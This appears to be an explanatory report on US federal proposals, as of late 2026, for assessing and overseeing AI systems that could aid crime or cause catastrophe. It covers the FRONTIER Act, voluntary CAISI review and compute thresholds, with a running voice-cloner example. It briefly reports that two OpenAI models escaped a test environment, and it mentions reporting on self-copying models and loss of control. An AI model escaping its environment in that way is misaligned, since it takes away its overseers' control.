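# Federal impact assessments for AI systems that could be used for crime

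## What a misuse assessment is and what US law requires now

A misuse assessment is a developer's written judgment, made before releasing an AI system, of which crimes the system could help people commit, how much it would help, and what would reduce that help. Members of Congress have proposed other kinds of AI assessment since 2019, at first to catch biased or faulty decisions and more recently to prevent catastrophes. A federal requirement to assess how an AI system could help people commit ordinary crimes would be new.

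A small company might be about to release a voice-cloning tool. A customer uploads a short recording of someone's voice and types a sentence, and the tool produces audio that sounds like that person saying it. Audiobook publishers and people losing their speech to illness want this tool. Scammers want it too, because they can use it to phone a grandmother in her grandson's voice or an accounts department in the chief executive's.

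Under a misuse duty, the company would first identify the crimes the tool suits. These would certainly include impersonation scams, and perhaps extortion with a faked recording or getting past a bank that identifies customers by voice. The company would then have the harder task of working out what this release adds, since swindlers already have other cloning tools and many manage without cloning. The new tool might be cheaper, more convincing, or able to work in languages that older tools handle badly. Next, the company would review its safeguards, meaning the measures that reduce misuse. These could include requiring proof that the speaker agreed, checking customers' identities, or watching for accounts that clone one stranger after another. Finally, the company would have to decide whether the risk that remains, called the residual risk, is acceptable and give its reasons.

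All of that would go into a file, along with the tests, the names of the people who ran them and the options the company turned down. The public would see a shorter version that leaves out anything that could serve as instructions. Developers of large models already publish something similar, a transparency report on a model's uses, limits and risk tests, often called a system card or model card. The whole file would change if the company meant to release the tool as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download. The company could then no longer monitor users or take the tool back, and most of its safeguards would no longer work.

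### Definitions

"Impact assessment" is an older and broader term than "misuse assessment." The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence* describes an impact assessment as a tool for ensuring that an organization weighs a system's benefits and drawbacks before using it. The organization does this work itself. If it brings in an outsider to evaluate the system, the Center calls that an audit. The Center uses "risk assessment" for a review that looks for threats and vulnerabilities but doesn't consider benefits. By that definition, a misuse assessment is a kind of risk assessment, although the company also considers benefits when it decides whether to release the system.

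Criminal misuse means a person's use of an AI system to commit or prepare a crime. It excludes harm that the system causes by mistake or on its own. The distinction matters because the usual forms of impact assessment are designed to find mistakes. The Center summarizes the exercise as asking about the intended use and "for whom could it fail?" But when a criminal uses a voice clone to fool the grandmother, the system is working as its makers intended, so a search for malfunctions would miss the misuse.

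### Capability, risk and impact

People often conflate what an AI system can do, what criminals will do with it, and what harm results, even though each needs different evidence.

Capability is what the system can do. A company can test it before release, for example by checking whether listeners in a laboratory can tell a cloned voice from the real one. Developers usually look for dangerous capabilities by red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help or output from a system.

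Risk also depends on how many criminals want a cloned voice, what they use now, and whether the safeguards would stop them or only briefly delay them. A mediocre tool that is free and works in bulk can therefore carry more risk than a very capable one that few criminals can get. Impact is the actual harm, in money lost and people hurt. Nobody can measure it before the system is released, so an assessment made before then can only forecast it.

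The harm that releasing a tool adds can be much smaller than the total harm criminals do with it, as some invented figures show. Suppose voice scams would cost Americans $100 million next year if the company never released its tool. That is the baseline, the amount of crime to expect without the new system, given the tools criminals already have. If the expected figure with the release is $104 million, the added harm, also called marginal risk, is $4 million. Yet prosecutors might later find that the tool was used in scams that cost victims $20 million, because many of the swindlers who used it would otherwise have used a rival product. The $20 million in losses is real, but it is five times the harm the release added.

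### From environmental review to algorithms

The idea of making an institution study the harm it might do before it acts comes from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement on the environmental effects of major projects and on the alternatives. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act doesn't require an agency to choose the least harmful option. AI raises the same question of whether an assessment should ever be able to stop a project.

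Privacy law borrowed the idea of an impact assessment. In 2002 Congress required federal agencies to prepare privacy impact assessments before they build or buy systems that hold personal information. In 2018 the European Union's data protection regulation put a similar duty on private companies whose use of data is likely to put people at high risk. These assessments cover criminals who might steal the data, but not customers who might use the product to harm someone else.

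Impact assessments for algorithms came later. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group, proposed an "Algorithmic Impact Assessment" to help communities decide whether a system should be used at all. Canada's federal government built a questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, which produces a score that determines how much oversight a project needs. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the score reflects the system's design, algorithm and data, the type of decision, and the impact. The Center also reports that in 2020 South Korea became the first country to include AI impact assessments in national legislation.

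These schemes all assume that the party assessing the harm is also the one causing it, such as an agency that builds a dam or a lender whose software turns down the wrong applicants. Criminal misuse involves another person with his own intentions, who will compare tools and try to get around their safeguards. The older method doesn't include a way to predict what he will do.

### Federal attempts before 2025

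The longest-running federal proposal would require algorithmic impact assessments. Its supporters, including the privacy group EPIC (2025), say it was first introduced in 2019. Senator Ron Wyden and eleven colleagues introduced the Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* in September of that year. It defined an impact assessment as the "ongoing study and evaluation" of an automated decision system and its impact on consumers. The bill covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care and the like. It would have applied to companies with more than $50 million in average annual receipts, more than $250 million in equity value, or identifying data on more than a million consumers. The thresholds were lower for firms that supply such companies with decision systems, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity.

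The bill would have required a company to test performance, including differences by race, sex, age and disability, and to examine privacy, the origin of its data and the consumer's chance to contest a decision. The company would also have had to describe the process that the new system replaced, which the bill called the "baseline process", so the bill already provided for comparison with what came before. It did not require an assessment of criminal users, and the closest requirement was to consider whether certain uses needed a "guard rail" or a ban in the terms of use.

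Companies would have had to send a summary to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, before deployment and every year after that, but could have kept the full assessment internal. The FTC would have had two years to write the rules, which would have taken effect two years later. The voice-cloning company would have had nothing to file, since its tool isn't used to decide who gets a loan or a job. The 2023 bill never got out of committee. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the Senate version as pending in committee in September 2026.

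A bipartisan group led by Senator John Thune took a lighter approach in November 2023 with S. 3312, the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. Organizations that deploy "critical-impact" systems would have had to complete a risk assessment at least 30 days before release, update it every two years, and send the Commerce Department a report within 90 days of finishing. Under those deadlines, the government could lawfully have received the report as late as 60 days after release. The sponsors may have found this acceptable because the bill also barred the Secretary of Commerce from blocking a release based on the report.

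As introduced, the bill counted a system as critical-impact if it helped make decisions in biometric identification, critical infrastructure or criminal justice (the work of police and courts) in a way that put rights or safety at significant risk. Developers had a smaller role than deployers. They would have had to give their business customers the system's "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks and a list of permitted and prohibited uses and users. A developer could have listed fraud as a risk or as a prohibited use, but the text didn't call for any estimate of it. The Senate Commerce Committee reported an amended version on December 18, 2024, but the bill died when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

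The executive branch came closer to addressing misuse. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) reproduces the definition from the rule that followed. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful hacking, and escaping human control. A model met the definition even if its developer shipped it with safeguards, so the test was strictly one of capability, and on this point it was stricter than anything in the two Senate bills.

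In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and in September it proposed to make the reporting regular. Any US company or person planning a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations within six months would have to notify the department each quarter, then answer its questions within 30 days. The questions would cover, among other topics, the results of red-teaming on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves (Federal Register, 2024).

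Hacking is the only item on that list that ordinary criminals also make money from. The legal basis probably explains the choice. Commerce was relying on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense, and it had to justify each question in those terms. Questions about scams against pensioners would have been hard to justify. The rule also hardly required companies to test anything, since it covered only red-teaming they had already done. All their answers would have been confidential. The voice-cloning company would never have heard from the department, because a tool like that needs a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.

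President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Biden administration had never issued a final rule, as Robusto explains in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, and a general freeze on new regulations then halted the proposal. Some Republicans in Congress had already objected to using the Defense Production Act for this purpose. In a further order, published at the end of January (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. The January 2024 survey, which was confidential and answered by a handful of companies at most, is therefore probably the closest the United States has come to a compulsory federal misuse report.

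### The position in December 2026

No federal statute or regulation now requires an AI developer to assess how criminals could use its system, or to publish such an assessment. President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). In Congress, eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) still described a federal standard as something the midterm elections "could bring". California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on the most capable models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

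Federal laws on common crimes target people other than AI developers. Fraud statutes apply to the person who commits the fraud, whatever software he used. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the one enacted AI law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them, but it imposes no requirements on the developer of the image generator.

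Pending bills are harder to be sure about because there are so many. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would require developers to assess catastrophic risk, which it defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The August 2026 edition of Steptoe's tracker also lists an AI fraud bill, and another that would require checks on advertisers' identities and on scam advertisements. No prominent bill would make developers assess the risk of fraud, extortion or sexual images before release, though a lesser-known one could be in committee.

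## What the federal proposals would require

The federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ most in how much power they give to somebody other than the developer. They range from letting a company choose whether to show its model to the government to letting an official keep the model off the market. Nearly all of them concern catastrophes and so would require nothing of the voice-cloning company. They still matter for ordinary crime because, if Congress wanted developers to assess fraud or extortion, it would probably add that duty to one of these schemes instead of creating a new one. The scheme's reviewers and penalties would then apply to the new duty.

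In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported "dozens" of AI bills across the two chambers in mid-September, some of them meant to help the industry grow. Only a handful would require anyone to examine a model's dangers.

### Voluntary review

The least demanding arrangement is the only one already in effect. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, leads the evaluations of the models' capabilities and security.

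President Trump broadened this approach on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, under which developers can let officials try their strongest models for up to 30 days before launch, according to AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The previous draft, which Trump postponed in May, had allowed 90 days. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), described the shorter period as a win for the industry.

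A developer that stays out of the review faces no penalty. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could presumably provide its model for three days and still count as taking part. The White House accord of September 29 kept the review voluntary.

The administration kept its framework confidential, so it is hard to say how the review works. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on September 9, urged Trump to publish the framework. The secrecy matters particularly for ordinary crime, because outsiders can't check whether the reviewers consider fraud or sexual images, and a review of "capabilities and security" probably doesn't cover them.

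One strength of voluntary review is that government staff get to use the model before the public does. The leading House bill wouldn't give them that early access.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Two other Republicans and one other Democrat also sponsor it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, with a second referral to the Science Committee. It has not become law.

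The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. By the time it releases a new model, every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It would also have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as theft of a model's trained parameters or loss of control over a model. If people were in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to tell the police.

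Large developers would have additional duties. Each would have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework would explain what level of capability the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for that level, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. Large developers would also register with the Commerce Department and, normally every three months, send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

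A large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would not judge whether the framework itself was adequate. If a framework required only tests for help with biological weapons, an auditor who found that the company had run them properly would have to report compliance, even if the company had badly misjudged other dangers. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would limit this problem, but only for the dangers they covered.

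The bill would require the very largest developers to hire a second outsider with a broader job, an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and remedies are good enough. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it is doing about any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. By day 30, the company would have to send the government a report containing that opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment.

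The model could be in public use for that whole month. The bill would not require a verifier to examine a new model before release. If a verifier reported in December and the company released a much stronger model in January, the next scheduled report might not come until June. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, and a verifier that concluded its earlier findings no longer held would have seven days to say so, but both steps depend on someone noticing a reason to act.

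Verification would take a long time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have up to a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier with room for clients gets its license. If officials and companies used all the time available, the first verifier would begin work at least a year and a half after enactment, and its first report could come six months later.

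#### What happens after a bad report

A developer that breaks the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A company that published its transparency report 30 days late could face up to $30 million in penalties. The US Attorney General or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue.

The largest developers could be fined for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, missing a report or misstating the facts. The fines don't plainly cover a company that receives a recommendation, explains why it disagrees, and changes nothing. The verifier's opinion goes to the department, so the Under Secretary would learn of the refusal and could order another assessment. The bill also calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might cover such a company, but the phrase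 appears among the rules for licensing verifiers and may apply only to verifiers.

The Secretary of Commerce would have emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, without warning if there was no time to give it. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million per day, and a person who willfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

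These are serious powers, but the bill would still leave the release decision to the company when a model's expected harm outweighs its benefits without catastrophe being imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers would weigh the costs and benefits themselves while having strong reasons to release. The objection seems right about release, but it slightly overstates how much of the weighing is left to developers. Verifiers would also have to apply the bill's standard of "acceptable" mitigation, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, although they would do so later and only for the largest companies.

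The weakest part of the FRONTIER Act may be the office in charge of it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill names an Under Secretary in a definition but authorizes no money, grants no hiring authority and allows very limited fees. The new official would have to assemble a staff and write three sets of regulations in 180 days. The June draft, which the sponsors called the Great American AI Act, relied on an existing office. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, developers would have sent incident reports to CAISI, most of them within 15 days.

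On June 25, the House Science Committee advanced another Obernolte bill, which would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If both bills passed as written, Commerce would have an established testing center and a new regulator with no testers of its own.

The FRONTIER Act counts extortion and theft, including theft by false pretenses, only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident crosses the bill's very high threshold of harm. A swindler who types a script into a voice cloner is plainly overseeing it, so the bill would not count that fraud. The company that makes the cloner is also much too small for the bill to cover. The bill excludes small companies deliberately, and a statement in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER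 Act* presents the spending test as a way to let smaller innovators build products without federal red tape.

### Assigned evaluators and early access

In November 2026 Trahan proposed revisions that address two of the weaknesses above. Developers would be assigned evaluators instead of choosing their own, and the government could issue corrective orders. The first change is important because an evaluator chosen by a developer has to consider whether it will be chosen again. The second would supply the missing step between writing a critical report and declaring an emergency, if officials could use the orders before a danger became imminent.

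The SAFE AI Act belongs in this middle range too, though it is so far an outline and not a bill.

A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, provided for access to a model 45 days before its release. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it. The bill's period was 15 days longer than the maximum in Trump's order, but the larger difference is that a statute would have set it. A company can shorten a voluntary review to meet its launch date.

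OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published in early June in the same week as Trump's order, is stricter than Warner's plan in one way and looser in another. It would keep much of what state laws already require, such as published frameworks, incident reports and yearly outside audits. It would add a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once the center can do the work. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

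*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a clause-by-clause critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the blueprint relies on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. There is no accepted way to measure a model's progress toward speeding up AI research by itself, or the risk of losing control of it. Evaluators have not agreed on common methods even for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The blueprint leaves CAISI to develop the missing methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. It also never defines "severe risk", although the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

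Khan's practical worry is that Congress could displace state laws before it has built a competent evaluator. Displacing the laws takes only a sentence of legislation, but building the evaluator takes years, so there could be a period when the state laws are gone and the federal replacement doesn't work.

This objection seems strong against displacing state law early but weaker against the evaluations themselves. CAISI is already evaluating models under the voluntary agreements, and an imperfect test whose result is only advisory can still find something useful. Testers also tend to improve with practice. The deadline rule is harder to defend. As Khan observes, it makes the requirement weakest when the center is busiest, because a model that nobody had time to examine is released anyway. She would prefer a limited extension.

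Khan also notes that the blueprint defines safety by catastrophic cases and leaves out fraud, privacy and discrimination. She considers this the plan's most consequential choice. She finds it defensible because the plan covers the catastrophes, and convenient because it shifts work away from the companies. The blueprint doesn't specify which rules would deal with the harms it omits.

### Powers to block a release

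Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the oldest of the stronger bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would create a testing program at the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and the model's trained parameters. They could not release a system without complying, and those that did would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

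The bill would at first make release depend on taking part in the tests, but it sets no pass mark. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* therefore goes slightly too far in describing this as pre-market approval. Any approval system would come later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, based on the test results. This sequence has some merit because Congress would see what the tests can detect before deciding how much should depend on them.

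The Department of Energy's laboratories run some of the world's most capable supercomputers and have long experience with classified work. This makes them suited to testing AI systems for weapons risks, but they have no particular knowledge of scams.

According to Khan, Anthropic's framework is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. The company published the framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

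Her complaint about missing methods is a bigger problem for this plan than for OpenAI's. An adviser can simply report that a result is ambiguous, but an official with a veto has to approve or reject the model anyway, and then defend that decision against a company that may have spent billions of dollars on it. Aircraft certification relies on decades of agreed engineering standards, and AI testing has few. A government could still start with a veto over the dangers it knows how to test for and add others as the methods improve.

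Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, a senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has a framework that also belongs in this stronger group. Senators have also held talks about a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A developer would have to be ready to show later that it had been careful, and a written misuse assessment would be good evidence. Unlike a licensing test, a duty of care would not require an official to approve a model in advance. Depending on how senators drafted it, it could reach ordinary crime more easily than anything else in this section, because crimes such as swindlers' use of a voice cloner are entirely foreseeable.

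Some members of Congress are more interested in a reliable way to stop a model after release than in tests beforehand. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

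This would conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which dates from the same week. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary is the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the act's section on emergency orders. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security would have a good argument for ignoring it.

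These powers to stop a model are not much use if it is open-weight and already released, because the company can't take it back. If the government wants a say over such a model, it needs to have that say before release.

### Government assessments of the threat

A few bills would require the government to do the assessments and place no requirements on developers. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, from Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, would require the Department of Homeland Security to report each year on how terrorist groups are using generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images and sound). Steptoe's tracker doesn't list it among enacted laws.

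In a misuse assessment, a developer starts with one tool and asks which criminals might want it, whereas the department would start with the criminals and ask which tools they use. The department can draw on intelligence and arrests, and it can see groups switching between products, which no single developer can. Companies need this information to estimate a baseline. But the department would be studying tools already in circulation, so its report would come too late to change their release. The report might also not name any particular model.

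The AI PLAN Act, which Representatives Zach Nunn and Josh Gottheimer introduced in 2025, deals more directly with common crime. It would require the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce departments to prepare a strategy against the use of AI in financial crimes, including fraud. The bill would not require developers to test their products.

Other bills on common crimes target the offender. One passed the Senate on January 13, 2026. According to Steptoe's summary, it would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue people who knowingly make or distribute them. To sue, a victim would have to find the person responsible.

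None of these bills would require developers to assess how their systems could be used for ordinary crime, but government studies of such crime would help developers comply with a law that did. If the government published what it knew about voice scams, a voice-cloning company would no longer have to guess how many would happen without its product.

### Company, private auditor or government tester

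Every proposal here begins with the developer assessing itself, because it has advantages an outsider can't match. Its engineers know how they trained the model, can test it months before anyone else sees it, and can try a safeguard and revise it the same day. But the company also wants to release the model. A published framework and the threat of a fine can keep it from lying about its tests, but they do much less to keep it from honestly persuading itself that an awkward result isn't important.

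A private auditor has less reason to fool itself, depending on who pays it. The FRONTIER Act would license only verifiers that are independent of the AI industry, but the company under review would pay their fees. The market would be tiny, since Khan estimates that there are about five frontier developers. A verifier with two clients could lose half its income if it annoyed one of them. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they review, but a large accounting firm can afford to lose a client.

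To discourage lenient verification, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would risk very little beyond its license. Assigning the evaluators, as in Trahan's November revisions, looks like the better remedy, because the company could no longer reward a lenient one with repeat business.

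The private reviewers would have good access on paper. The yearly auditor and the verifier could both see unredacted records and interview staff. The developer could make the auditor work on its premises and forbid it to take notes, but any limits on the verifier would have to be narrow. Neither would automatically get classified intelligence about what terrorists or foreign governments are attempting.

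A government tester could get what it needs, but not just by being part of the government. Khan lists what is missing, including security clearances for CAISI's staff and channels for other agencies to share their data. The June House draft implied funding of roughly $100 million a year. At that level, Khan sees computing power as less of an obstacle than staffing, because nearly everyone who knows how to evaluate a frontier model has worked at a frontier lab and could earn more by going back. A government tester would not depend on a developer's fees, but some of its staff might be thinking about their next job at a lab. It would also answer to a president, who may have his own reasons to favor one company or be hard on another.

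The private market for these assessments barely exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government do them first, then gradually hand work over to approved private firms while keeping the authority to step in. Khan leans toward the same approach. The usual argument for private assessors is that officials have too much to inspect. The federal government uses them to vet the security of cloud services for this reason, but five developers are few enough for officials to assess themselves.

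That argument is convincing for catastrophes. It is weaker if the duty also covers ordinary crime, because the duty would then apply to companies that make voice cloners and image generators and to many small firms, and CAISI could not test all of their products. A federal misuse duty would probably need private assessors for most companies and government testers for the few most capable models. It would also need different experts, because the main proposals put Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security in charge of reviewing or stopping AI systems, while the agencies that hear from fraud victims every day are the FTC and the FBI.

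Companies care most about delay. The FRONTIER Act's reviews would add none, since companies wouldn't have to wait for its verifiers before releasing a model. The voluntary review can take up to 30 days, and Warner's bill allowed 45. These time limits are realistic only if the reviewer can keep up. Suppose a testing center can evaluate two models a month and developers submit four. Under OpenAI's deadline rule, about half the models would be released without evaluation. If every model had to wait for its test, twelve would be in the queue after six months. Khan's extension would help during a temporary rush, but not if the center was permanently too small. A law that requires testing before release therefore has to settle the center's budget as well as the deadline.

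### The next Congress

All of these bills have little time left, because any that haven't become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. In mid-September, Rep. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, pressed House leaders to act immediately, according to Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). A day later, by Saxena's account, all eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer were still waiting to reach the House floor.

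The sponsors can reintroduce their bills in January with different text. A member who publishes revisions in November, only weeks before this Congress ends, is probably writing for the next one. If so, the new version of the FRONTIER Act may include assigned evaluators and corrective orders from the start, and debate would shift to how early those orders could apply. The Senate is harder to predict. Cruz has already shown that one determined opponent can stop a bill that provides for 45 days of access, a much weaker power than a veto.

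Trump's executive order does not expire when the current Congress ends. In January, developers will still be able to voluntarily offer CAISI a new frontier model for up to 30 days.

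## Which systems and which crimes would be covered

Before Congress could add ordinary crime to any of these schemes, it would have to decide which developers must do assessments and which crimes those assessments must cover. It could easily get one right and the other wrong. For example, a law might cover every maker of voice cloners but require them to assess only the risk of biological weapons, or it might require fraud assessments only from the few companies with the most powerful models.

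Four hypothetical systems show how much the choice of trigger matters. A large laboratory sells an AI agent that can find people online, write to them and handle their replies for days. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. A year later the laboratory releases a second agent with the same abilities, but because its methods have improved, the training took only 8 × 10^25 operations. A start-up with $20 million in revenue offers an image generator for anyone to download. The fourth system is the small company's voice cloner.

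### Training compute

The FRONTIER Act starts from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the U.S. House text, a frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. The count includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other substantial changes to an earlier model. So a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by stopping the main run at 9 × 10^25 operations and then training the model for another 2 × 10^25.

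The bill doesn't make clear whether a company has "trained" a frontier model if it downloads somebody else's and trains it a little more. The finished model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but this company supplied only a small fraction of them.

Compute is useful to legislators because it is a single number that developers can roughly predict before they start. California's law on frontier models directs the state's Department of Technology to weigh several criteria when it recommends new definitions. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, these include whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two, but outsiders mostly have to guess how much a developer used.

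A bigger problem is that the compute used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to what it can do. The best evidence came in December, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan credits rapid progress in training methods. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the main training run, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The bill's way of counting therefore wouldn't push those models over the threshold.

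Anthropic's strongest models may still be above the bill's compute threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, thinks the Fable and Mythos models probably are. He also guesses that this year's improvements in methods get about three times as much out of the same compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer starting now could match it with about 10^26, and one more modest improvement would leave an equally capable model outside the bill. Nesov had earlier put another family of Claude models at 3 × 10^26 and lowered his estimate after Kaplan's disclosure, which suggests that outsiders can't check these figures reliably.

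The bill would require transparency reports only for frontier models. A company could therefore be in the bill's top tier, with an auditor and a verifier, and not have to report on most of the models it sold that year.

The Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it, and the review every two years would cover only whether an increase is warranted. This fits badly with the same provision's call for a threshold that covers only the models that pose catastrophic risk and accounts for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold. If officials concluded in 2028 that developers could build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, they would have to ask Congress to amend the law.

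Kaplan's disclosure suggests that capable models falling below the threshold are already a more pressing problem than ordinary companies crossing it as chips get cheaper. Letting the threshold move only upward is still defensible, since it could spare those companies and Congress may not want an agency to be able to extend its own reach. But California's process is better suited to catching models that fall below the threshold. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the state law, the Department of Technology can advise the Legislature to redefine who is subject to it. This is slower than a regulation, but nothing in the process as described rules out advice to lower the threshold.

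The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute, which would cover the second agent but not the image generator or the voice cloner, assuming both are small models. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a huge number of harmless systems.

### Company size, capability and use

The FRONTIER Act uses company size to decide how much a frontier developer must do. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Both tests include affiliates, so a company can't avoid them by moving its research into a subsidiary. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the state's test for a large developer as more than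 $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, with no spending test. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion and sold almost nothing would therefore fall outside California's upper tier, and outside the federal large-developer tier until its revenue passed $50 million.

A developer's size could also work as a trigger by itself. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and applies to anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. That would cover both of the laboratory's agents. It would certainly cover Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money pays for serving customers, which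 the FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't count as development, but the rest would still be more than enough to qualify. Accountants already know how to check spending. However, swindlers don't care how much a developer spent, and this trigger would exempt both start-ups.

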